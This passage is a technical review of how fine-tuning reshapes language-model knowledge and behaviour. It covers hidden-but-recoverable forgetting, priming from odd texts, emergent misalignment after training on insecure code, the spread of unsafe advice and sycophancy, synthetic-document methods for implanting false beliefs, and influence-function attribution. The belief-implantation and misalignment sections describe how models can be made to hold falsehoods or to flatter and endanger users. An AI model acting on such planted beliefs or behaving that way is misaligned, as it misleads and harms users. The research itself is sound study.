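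The shift grows when the bracketed expression in the numerator is positive. With $\sigma = 1$, the shared margin might be 0.3 early on and the individual margin −0.4. If $s$ is 0.5, the expression is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the shift grows. Once the model gives answers from the right half, a push towards that half no longer helps it choose among them, so the shared margin drops to, say, 0.02. If the individual margin has meanwhile risen to 0.4 and $s$ to 1.1, the expression is 0.02 − 0.44 = −0.42, and the shift shrinks towards 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. Without normalization, the term with $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ disappears, and in the simulation the old facts never came back.

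If this account is right, recovery should depend on how well the model has learned the new facts, not on the number of training steps. Changing the learning rate and batch size in the transformer moved the lowest point for A from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. With 125 new people instead of 500, however, A began to recover only once the model recalled 89% of the new facts, so there is no universal threshold. In all these variations, the shift in the associative memory peaked when the individual margin turned positive.

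Recovery is also incomplete, because training removes the shift more and more slowly as the errors on the new facts disappear, and the second matrix stays somewhat biased toward the new answers. In the associative memory, freezing that matrix during fine-tuning raised the recovered recall of A from 56% to 61%.

### Drift that nothing reverses

The fact-specific drift was only −0.012 in the worked example, but no term in the equations counteracts it, and it accumulates as long as the new facts produce errors. When the associative memory got a fact from A wrong, its answer was about twice as likely to match the new fact with the most similar key as a randomly chosen new fact. So this part of the damage can sometimes be traced to a particular new fact, whereas all the new facts contribute to the common shift.

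To test whether the collapse causes any of the lasting loss, Palit and colleagues removed the shared component from the update at every training step. The memory still learned the new facts, and recall of A never collapsed. But after 5,000 steps recall of A was 45%, compared with 51% after ordinary training, so preventing the collapse had not reduced the lasting loss. Replaying some old facts reduced the collapse much more than the lasting loss. When every batch included 16 of the 128 facts in A, the lowest recall of the others rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%.

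Unlike Group A, Group B avoids the collapse because its answers lie in the half that the shift favours. But its facts compete directly with the new ones, so its recall declines gradually throughout fine-tuning, and removing the shift barely helps. An engineer who checked both groups early in fine-tuning would probably worry about A, although further training does not reverse most of B's losses.

### Subtracting the shift

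For the transformer, Palit and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning had changed the output scores of the facts in A, averaged these changes over all facts about the same attribute, and subtracted the average from each fact's scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. In the version with MLP layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

The old facts must have survived in the model, because the correction itself could not have supplied the answers. Everyone in A gets the same correction for a given attribute, so it can't contain any information about who comes from where. It could reveal which half the answers are in, but a guess from the correct half would still be right less than 2% of the time. With the trained mask that reverses direct edits, it was hard to rule out that the mask had supplied the answers.

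The common shift explains only part of the collapse in recall. When the researchers kept the average change and removed the fact-specific ones, recall still fell and recovered, but it fell less far. The shift leaves many old answers only slightly more likely than the new ones, and the drift then makes them less likely.

Both attention and MLP weights can produce the shift. In the attention-only transformer, restoring the attention value and output weights to their earlier state removed 84% of it. In the transformer with MLP layers, those attention weights and the MLP weights each accounted for about half. The weights that determine where attention goes contributed little in either case. *How do language models learn facts?*, which shares an author with this work, had found that attention patterns stayed stable while recall of old biographies collapsed. It described much of the old knowledge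 as erased. Some of it may only have been hidden, but it isn't clear that the same explanation applies, because synthetic biographies don't normally keep the new answers separate from the old ones.

### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues next fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters, and tracked 422 CounterFact facts that it already stored. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of them, where recall means that the first token of the answer ranks above every other token. In one run, the new facts gave 250 invented people real employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, assigned at random. In another, the new facts were 1,415 true facts about products and their manufacturers that the model had not stored. To imitate the separation between A and B′, the researchers chose new answers whose first tokens never matched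 those of the old answers they tracked.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, then dropped. In every case that improved, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers, but had ranked a continuation that was not an answer even higher. Fine-tuning on texts that state facts made the model more likely to give an answer.

The old facts in this model come in many different phrasings, so there is no single set of hidden states to average, and the researchers changed the weights instead. The update to any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, each responding to one direction in the input and pushing the output along one direction. In the associative memory, the common shift comes from a piece that responds to $\mu$. While this shift is forming, it should dominate the update and so appear in the largest piece, known as the top singular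 direction.

At each test, the researchers subtracted the largest piece from the update of each of the 112 attention and MLP matrices. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size instead. They then put the trained weights back and continued training.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | After removing the top direction | After removing a random direction | New facts recalled | After removing the top direction |
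|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

With invented people, recall had fallen 59 points by step 80, and removing the top direction restored 49 of them. With products, recall had fallen 32 points by step 400, and the same procedure restored 24. The procedure uses only the difference between two sets of weights and no information about the old facts, so the restored answers must have come from the model.

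The random control is fairly weak, because removing a random direction from a large matrix will hardly affect anything the model uses. Removing the second-largest direction, or shrinking the whole update, would be a stricter comparison. The edit also lowers recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% in one case, so it might just undo part of the fine-tuning. To check this, the researchers compared the edited model with an earlier stage of ordinary training that had the same recall of the new facts. In the product run, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. When both recalled 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%. The edit therefore does more than undo some of the training, although its advantage was smaller late in the run.

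Using this method as a repair would lose too many of the new facts. It also requires the original weights, and anyone who has those could simply go back to the old model. The method is more useful for testing whether a fact that no longer appears in the output is still in the weights.

### Invented people and real products

After the collapse, recall of the old facts recovered on its own only in the run with invented people. The recovery appears modest in the table, from 28% at step 80 to 38% at step 400. With 1,000 invented people instead of 250, the collapse was deeper and lasted longer. In the product run, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

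Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a subject's name hints at the answer. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so once the model favours the right group of answers, the shared direction can't help it any further and training undoes the shift. A product's name does give a clue, as a car model's name suggests the carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, and training tends to preserve the shift. In the equation for $s$, this corresponds to a shared margin that stays high. If the margin stayed at 0.3 in the earlier example instead of dropping to 0.02, the shift would settle at 0.75 instead of 0.05.

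A rank-one piece can push cars and phones differently, because the size and even the direction of its push depend on the input. But in the associative memory every key contains the same amount of $\mu$, so that model doesn't include this possibility, and the explanation for products goes beyond what the researchers derived. The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, such as the number of possible answers, which was 66 for the invented people and 407 manufacturers for the products. A more direct test would use the same kind of subject throughout and change only whether its name predicts the answer.

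The real information used to update a model, such as company documents, is full of regularities that the model can use to learn faster. If the explanation is right, these regularities would also keep the old facts hidden. Continuing to train until the old facts return might then work only for facts as arbitrary as those in a random biography.

### Stored but out of reach

Psychologists distinguished stored memories from retrievable ones long before language models existed. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, read lists of words grouped by category to 929 high-school students, then asked them to write down what they remembered. Half the students in each class also received the category names, such as "four-footed animals", as cues. On the longest list, with one word in each of 48 categories, the cues increased recall by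 19.8 words, or 126%. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words students failed to recall without cues had been available in memory but not accessible. They also checked whether students had guessed words from the category names. On one list, guessing could account for about 0.16 of the 3.1 extra words that students with cues wrote down, much less than the gain in correct words.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network 100 random associations, then disturbed them by teaching it five more. Retraining on ten of the original associations at first improved the other 90 almost as much as those ten. They showed that this depends on overlap between the inputs. If two associations have inputs at right angles, retraining one does nothing for the other. In the associative memory of Palit and colleagues, the shared part of the keys plays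 the same role as this overlap.

Harvey and Stone's *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1995) came closer to the new result, because their network did not retrain on any of the old associations. After it had partly forgotten them, they trained it on a new set of unrelated ones. Recall of the old set improved after the first round of this training in 241 of 380 runs, but by the sixth round fewer than half the runs still showed an improvement. Their geometric explanation is that forgetting moves the weights away from a good solution, and in a space with very many dimensions, a step towards an unrelated target usually brings them slightly closer to that solution again. This effect doesn't require the new associations to have anything in common with the old ones, so it would not explain why only some kinds of new facts bring the old ones back.

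Later work on image classifiers measured forgetting in a network's outputs separately from forgetting in its internal activations. In one experiment from *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), accuracy on an old task fell from 85% to 63% after training on a new one. When the researchers fitted a new linear readout for the old task to the network's activations, the drop was only 5.7 points. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) calls a loss at the output shallow forgetting and a loss in the activations deep forgetting. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) described the stability gap, in which performance on old tasks drops sharply at the start of a new one and then recovers, although the network in its experiments kept training on stored examples of the old tasks.

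Palit and colleagues credit Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan with showing in 2024 that a different prompt can restore abilities that a language model seemed to have lost in fine-tuning. The name "spurious forgetting" comes from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the knowledge had survived, they retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not have supplied the answers. Copies from the first 150 steps got nearly all of them right, and a copy from the end of training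 got 96% right.

Zheng and colleagues describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. They attribute spurious forgetting to a loss of alignment. But the old and new questions had the same form, so it is unclear what the model was no longer aligned to. The common shift suggests, more specifically, that the model may have come to favour answers that were frequent in the new data. Palit and colleagues suggest this only as one possible form of the loss of alignment.

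Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. *InstructReplay* (2026) holds that forgetting after fine-tuning commonly reflects a change in how the model responds instead of a loss of capability.

### Another model, and a full one

Palit and colleagues tested their account in only one pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, but Zhou found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B (*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, 2026). Zhou taught the model invented facts and compared them with control facts, for which it had seen the same names and answers but never the link between them. The model then trained on about 3,000 other facts. After 100 steps, the odds it gave to the correct answer were only about 1.5 times as high for the taught facts as for the controls. By step 250, the ratio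 had risen to between 3 and 4.5, although the model had not seen the taught facts again.

Relearning the taught facts from step 100 also took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen. Facts for which it had first learned a wrong answer showed no such advantage over the controls, so the benefit came from the correct link and not just from practice with the question. O'Neill's single forgotten fact was slower to relearn than a new one, but Zhou's result is better evidence because it compares 192 facts in three separate runs. However, the model had only partly forgotten the taught facts at step 100, and the experiment does not identify what in the weights preserved them.

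A model may also lack the capacity to keep its old facts. Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that training a model on its own generated text alongside the new data nearly eliminated forgetting, as long as the model had spare capacity. Models that pretraining had nearly saturated could not store new information without overwriting old information. Removing a direction from the update would not restore facts lost this way unless the remaining weights still held enough of them.

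## One strange text that changes answers to unrelated questions

Training on new text can hide an old fact, and it can also make the new text turn up in answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, trained language models on one odd text at a time and found that a word from the text became more likely in unrelated sentences. They call this priming, a psychology term for how exposure to one thing influences a person's response to a related one. The less probable the word was before training, the further it tended to spread. This makes the side effect predictable, but it does not show which weights produce it. Similar training can also spread new information usefully, as when a model applies a new fact to related questions.

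### Vermilion sand

Sun and colleagues used Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that range from plain facts to scrambled words. One text for "vermilion" describes hurricanes as popular meeting places that gather cold air in their centres, and ends with the claim that the usual colour of joy is vermilion.

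The models trained on batches of eight examples, taken either from a set of instructions with answers or from Wikipedia. The researchers replaced one example in each batch with the chosen text, for 20 consecutive batches when training on the instructions and 40 when training on Wikipedia. Each text had its own training run, so a full test of one model took 1,320 runs.

After training on the hurricane text, the model had to continue other sentences on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". It answered "vermilion", whereas before training it had described sand as grey or black. It also applied the word to human skin and to polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

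The priming score measures how much the keyword's probability grows, averaged over test sentences $T$:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \operatorname{mean}_T \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid T)}$$

Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.02 in the sentence about sand, and from 0.0002 to 0.01 in the one about water. The ratios are 200 and 50, so the score is their average, 125. A memorization score applies the same ratio to the keyword in its original text. Because both scores are relative, a word can have a high score and still be rare. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, but the model would almost never write it. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled text from the models and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often when its score was higher.

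### A forecast from one probability

The researchers compared eight measurements made before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's average error on it. The probability the model assigned to the keyword in its text correlated most strongly with later priming. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the text usually caused priming, and above that it caused very little. The pattern held in two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, in a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and in the open models Gemma-2B and Llama-7B. In the smaller PaLM 2, the pattern was already clear after Sun and colleagues had trained the model on a text three times, once every 20 batches.

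Dividing by small probabilities can't explain the result within one keyword, because the denominators are identical. All 110 texts for "vermilion", for example, share the same test sentences and the same starting model. A text that uses the word in a surprising way does leave it more probable in those sentences than a text that uses it as expected.

It is less obvious why surprising texts cause more priming. The first training step raises the keyword's score by almost the same amount in all surprising texts, since the error is 0.999 for a probability of one in a thousand and 0.99999 for one in a hundred thousand. But training has to keep raising the score for longer when the keyword starts out less probable. To reach a probability of 50%, the keyword's score must rise relative to the other tokens by 2.2 if it starts at 10%, by 6.9 if it starts at one in a thousand, and by 11.5 if it starts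 at one in a hundred thousand. If a fixed share of this rise carried over to other sentences about colour, more surprising texts would cause more priming.

Sun and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by tracking the memorization and priming scores over the first five training steps. In PaLM 2, texts with a larger rise in memorization also had a larger rise in priming. This relationship did not appear in Llama or Gemma, although the keyword's initial probability predicted priming in those models too. The researchers conclude that the mechanism is still unknown.

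The keyword's probability helps estimate the error in "error times overlap", but not the overlap between the hurricane text and a question about sand, which determines whether the answer to that question changes. The forecast is also an average over many sentences, computed from a single output before any weight has changed. An engineer could use it to set aside a risky document, but would still not know which answers to check or which weights to inspect.

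The pattern of the spread is weak evidence of overlap. Training on a text about a colour had much less effect on sentences about countries or jobs, as we would expect if prompts about colours have similar keys. However, the comparison counted how often the keyword appeared in generated text, and "vermilion" starts out far less likely in a sentence about countries. Even if training had raised its score equally everywhere, it would still appear less often there.

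Writing to the weights seems to matter. When Sun and colleagues put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker.

### Stepping stones and pruned updates

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite texts so that related words lead up to the keyword. They call the results stepping-stone texts. In one original text, the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first mentions the banana's usual yellow, then a bright red-orange, and finally vermilion. By that point the model assigns the keyword a much higher probability, so the surprise is spread over several words.

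They applied this to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, 48 in all. Texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score lower on a second test, but this can't explain the whole drop, because plain rewording and spelling out the claim's consequences both reduced priming less. The comparison is good evidence that surprise is one of the causes. But it may overstate the benefit, because the score measures only the exact keyword. If the rewritten banana text made the model more likely to call sand "red-orange", the score would not reflect that. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related words.

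Their other remedy, ignore-k pruning, changes the update instead of the text. After 20 training steps, it restores the earlier values of the 8% of weights that changed most and keeps all the other changes. The researchers found it while testing the opposite approach, which keeps only the largest changes. Keeping the top 15% preserved both the memorized text and the priming, but keeping only the next 15% reduced the priming.

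| Median reduction in priming | PaLM 2 | Gemma-2B | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone text | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Restoring the 8% of weights that changed most | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

The two methods reduced priming by roughly 50 to 95%, and the models still memorized the texts. Pruning also did not make PaLM 2 worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

Weakening the whole update could produce a similar result, so the pruning result doesn't establish that the largest changes hold the priming and the rest hold the text. Suppose training raises the score of "vermilion" by 18 in the hurricane text, where its probability was one in a hundred thousand, and by 5 in the sentence about sand. Shrinking both rises by a fifth lowers the word's probability in the hurricane text only from 99.8% to 95%, because it was close to the maximum. In the sentence about sand, the ratio of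 the word's probability after training to its probability before falls from about 148 to 55, or by 63%. This could account for much of the effect in Llama, where halving the priming score requires lowering the keyword's score by only 0.7. The 96% reduction in PaLM 2 is harder to explain this way, because it requires lowering the keyword's score by 3.2. Comparing the pruned update with one shrunk uniformly to the same size would show whether it matters which changes are removed.

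The pruning results also make it hard to say where the text itself is stored. The model could recite it with only the largest 15% of changes, and also without the largest 8%. Either the changes between the top 8% and the top 15% are enough, or the model can produce the text from more than one set of changes. The direct edits that Holmov and colleagues studied usually failed without their largest changes, but those edits altered only a single matrix, whereas ordinary training spreads changes over the whole model.

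### When general conduct changes

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves in other areas. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure computer code. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes these models as becoming misaligned in areas outside programming. One proposed explanation is that they generalized from the malicious intent they detected in the code.

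Terry's own experiment shows why such explanations need controls. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on just under 100 examples each, one to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and the other to name teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both changed in similar ways and in no consistent political direction. The original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5 out of 9, while both fine-tuned copies often gave 0. Both also occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, though the original almost always gave 9.

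Since the two sets of teams had much the same effect, most of the change probably came from what the datasets shared. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having, or may have become less coherent. The model trained on southern teams sometimes replied, when asked to explain why it had rated gay marriage 1, that it should have given a 9.

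Other behaviour spreads more regularly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on either medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other subjects. They repeated this with sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user too much. For each pair of subjects, the two rates lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

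$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. When models were trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, one line fitted the results for all models and training settings with an $R^2$ of 0.97, accounting for 97% of the variation in the transformed rates.

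That figure describes how well the line fits the data used to draw it. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. Their forecast also requires the rate of unsafe medical advice after training, whereas the forecast of priming needs only a probability from the model before training. Their forecast can save an engineer from testing a new model on every subject, but someone must first test other models to draw the lines.

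### Which layers learn, and which layers respond

Most training choices moved a model along the line without changing its slope much. For Qwen2.5-14B, using LoRA or varying the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small, changed the slope by at most 0.13. These choices reduced unsafe advice elsewhere mainly by reducing how much unsafe advice the model learned.

Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 in both cases. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 97.7% of the time would then give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 78% of the time if the first layers were trained and 59% if the last layers were. If it gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, the do-it-yourself rate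 would be 31% in both cases. Training the last layers therefore limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. For unsafe advice, the slope was lower for the last layers in 48 of 50 comparisons. Layer choice made almost no difference for sycophancy, which spread almost completely to other subjects either way.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether early layers hold a general tendency towards unsafe advice, which might explain this. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights. The vector was the average difference between activations on unsafe and safe answers, and they added it at one layer at a time. Steering produced the most unsafe advice in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layer where steering best brings out the behaviour therefore does not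 explain where training makes it spread. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not identify the best layer to edit for facts.

### A false baking temperature

Sometimes an update is meant to spread to related answers. If a model learns that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, it should also change its recipes and its estimates of how fast bakery ovens wear out. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts of this kind in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested how fully the model adopted them, which they call belief depth.

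Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, another model wrote varied articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the fact is true. Llama then trained on 40,000 of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary web text. To test whether the fact affected answers to related questions, the researchers gave the model practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, asked about the fact's consequences, and requested rough numerical estimates. The model passed these tests for most facts after document fine-tuning, and also when the prompt stated the fact persuasively. It did poorly after direct edits with AlphaEdit.

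The two more successful methods gave different results when the researchers challenged the model, either by telling it that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense, or by having another model argue against the fact over four turns. The model often abandoned facts it got from the prompt but kept most facts it learned from documents, except the most implausible ones. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

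The same training could also make the model mention the implanted fact too often in answers to unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues saw this happen when they trained without two extra steps, so they put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and mixed in the web text. The tag may give the model something specific to associate with bringing up cakes, while the web text gives it practice at writing about other things.

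### Telling wanted from unwanted spread inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences in the activations by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. After document fine-tuning, the probe usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except for the most implausible claims.

For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, then trained new probes to tell false statements from true ones, whether or not the statements had been implanted. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, even in subjects absent from their training. They missed the most plausible ones, including all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended. But a detectable difference does not show that the model treats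 a claim as false. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect the probes partly relied on this.

These probes examined the implanted claims, not the unrelated answers that training also changed. Someone could apply the same method to priming by training a model on the hurricane text and checking how a truth probe classifies "Sand is vermilion". If the probe still classified the sentence as false while the model kept writing it, priming would probably be raising the word's score without changing what the model represents about sand. If the probe classified it as true, the unwanted answer would resemble a successfully implanted fact. The test would need to control for probability, since a model may represent any sentence to which it assigns a high probability much as it represents a true one.

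Pruning could also test whether the wanted and unwanted kinds of spread depend on different weight changes. The memorization score only shows that a pruned model can still complete the original text. If restoring the most-changed weights stopped a model from mentioning cakes in unrelated answers but left its estimates for bakery ovens intact, the unwanted and wanted spread would depend at least partly on different weight changes. If both effects disappeared, reducing the unwanted spread would also reduce the wanted spread.

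Interpreting even a clear separation would require knowledge from outside the model. We know that an oven's temperature affects how fast it wears out and that the colour of joy has no bearing on the colour of sand. When Slocum and colleagues implanted the inverse cube law in a model, its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars also changed. Judging whether that was a sound inference or a stray association requires working out how the law would affect planetary orbits.

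## Tracing an answer back to the training documents

Sun and colleagues knew which text had made a model describe sand as vermilion, because they trained each model on only one odd text. An ordinary language model trains on millions of documents, and any of them could have influenced an answer. Training data attribution tries to narrow them down, usually by estimating what the model would have said without a given document. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that standard methods often miss the documents that taught a model an invented fact, but that some of these methods find nearly all of those documents after a change to the calculation. The task is harder to define for real facts, because an answer can depend on documents that don't state it, and many documents may state the same fact.

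### The model without the document

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and its training data included a certain travel guide. To find out whether the guide affected the answer, we could retrain the model without it and compare the probability of "Paris" in the two models. This leave-one-out test requires one retraining for each document tested. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters, very small by current standards, on 1,560,453 examples. Testing every example this way would have required another 1,560,453 training runs of 60,000 steps each.

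Random differences between runs would also hide many of the effects. Yu and colleagues took 50 facts that this model answered correctly and retrained it eight times on the same data with different random seeds. The new models got between 80 and 92% of the facts right. So if a fact disappears after retraining without the travel guide, the seed may be the cause, and finding out would take several runs with the guide and several without it.

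### Building an influence score

Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017 (*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, 2026). According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply them to large language models, in 2023.

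Instead of removing a document, the method considers what would happen if it counted slightly more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write this as an extra term in the training loss:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_j L(z_j,\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(d,\theta)\right]$$

The first term is the average loss over all $N$ training documents, and $\varepsilon$ is the small extra weight given to document $d$. Before we add the extra weight, the model is at a minimum, so the gradient of the average loss is zero. The new term adds $\varepsilon\nabla L(d)$ to the gradient, and the weights have to move until the gradient of the average loss cancels it. A small move $\Delta\theta$ changes that gradient by $H\Delta\theta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.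 The new minimum is therefore at $\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(d)$. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a question $q$ gives the change in that loss. Without the factor $-\varepsilon$, the result is the influence score:

$$I(d,q) = \nabla L(q)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

The document gradient, on the right, describes how training on the document moves the weights. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data, which constrains the weights more in some directions than in others. The query gradient measures how much the resulting movement affects this answer. If the score is positive, the document makes the answer more likely. Removing the document corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/N$, so the formula predicts that the loss on the question would rise by $I/N$.

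Suppose a model has two weights, the query gradient is (1, 1), and the gradients of documents A and B are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product with the query gradient gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Suppose also that the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, with no interaction between them. Dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 2/4 = 0.5 for A and 1/0.5 = 2 for B. A has the larger gradient, but moving the first weight would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, so removing A would change the model little.

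### Where large networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neither is usually true of a neural network. Developers rarely train to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, so the Hessian may have no inverse. The standard fixes make the Hessian invertible but change what the score estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would produce.

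A lesson's influence can be completely different from the effect of leaving it out, even in the two-weight memory. After the memory learns both capitals in alternating lessons, its weights are (1, −2). Counting the French lesson twice or half as much doesn't change them, because no other pair of weights gives zero error on both capitals. The French lesson's influence is therefore zero. But without that lesson, the memory returns −0.6 for France instead of 1.

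The Hessian's size is another obstacle, because it has a row and a column for every weight. The LoRA corrections that Yu and colleagues trained contain 129.9 million weights, so their Hessian would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ entries. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* notes that, for large models, the exact calculation can take more computation than the retraining it was meant to avoid.

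Practical methods approximate the Hessian or leave it out. EK-FAC approximates each layer's Hessian separately, using two much smaller matrices. TRAK first compresses every gradient into a few thousand numbers with a random projection, then estimates the Hessian from the compressed gradients. Grad-Dot ignores the Hessian and takes the dot product of the training document's gradient and the answer's gradient.

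### Invented functions with known sources

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT, to test these methods on facts whose source they knew. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, which the model could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. In one task, each invented function returns the same value for every input. The function f7, for example, always returns v7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each of 50 functions, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated tests. The test prompt, "The output of f7(67) is", uses a phrase that appears in none of these documents and an input from a range they don't cover.

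A second task teaches rules for sorting objects. A suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. The questions use a different noun, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties.

For each question, an attribution method ranks all the training documents. If $N$ documents state the fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked documents. The table shows recall on the function task for several numbers of documents per fact. The last column adds distractors, one-line documents such as "The output of g7(67) is v7" that use the question's wording and end in the right value but describe a different function. Without distractors, a random ranking would score about 0.02.

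| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, less compressed | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of TRAK's drop came from its compression. The standard version keeps 4,000 numbers per document. In a version that kept 126,976, recall fell only to 0.51.

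In the runs without distractors, training always took about 1,000 steps, so raising the number of documents per fact from one to 50 reduced the number of times the model trained on each document from 200 to four. It also raised the number of documents to rank from 50 to 2,500. With ten documents per fact, doubling the number of facts from 50 to 100 cut EK-FAC's recall from 0.67 to 0.22, although most methods changed less. Competition from documents about other facts may therefore explain part of EK-FAC's decline as the number of documents per fact rose.

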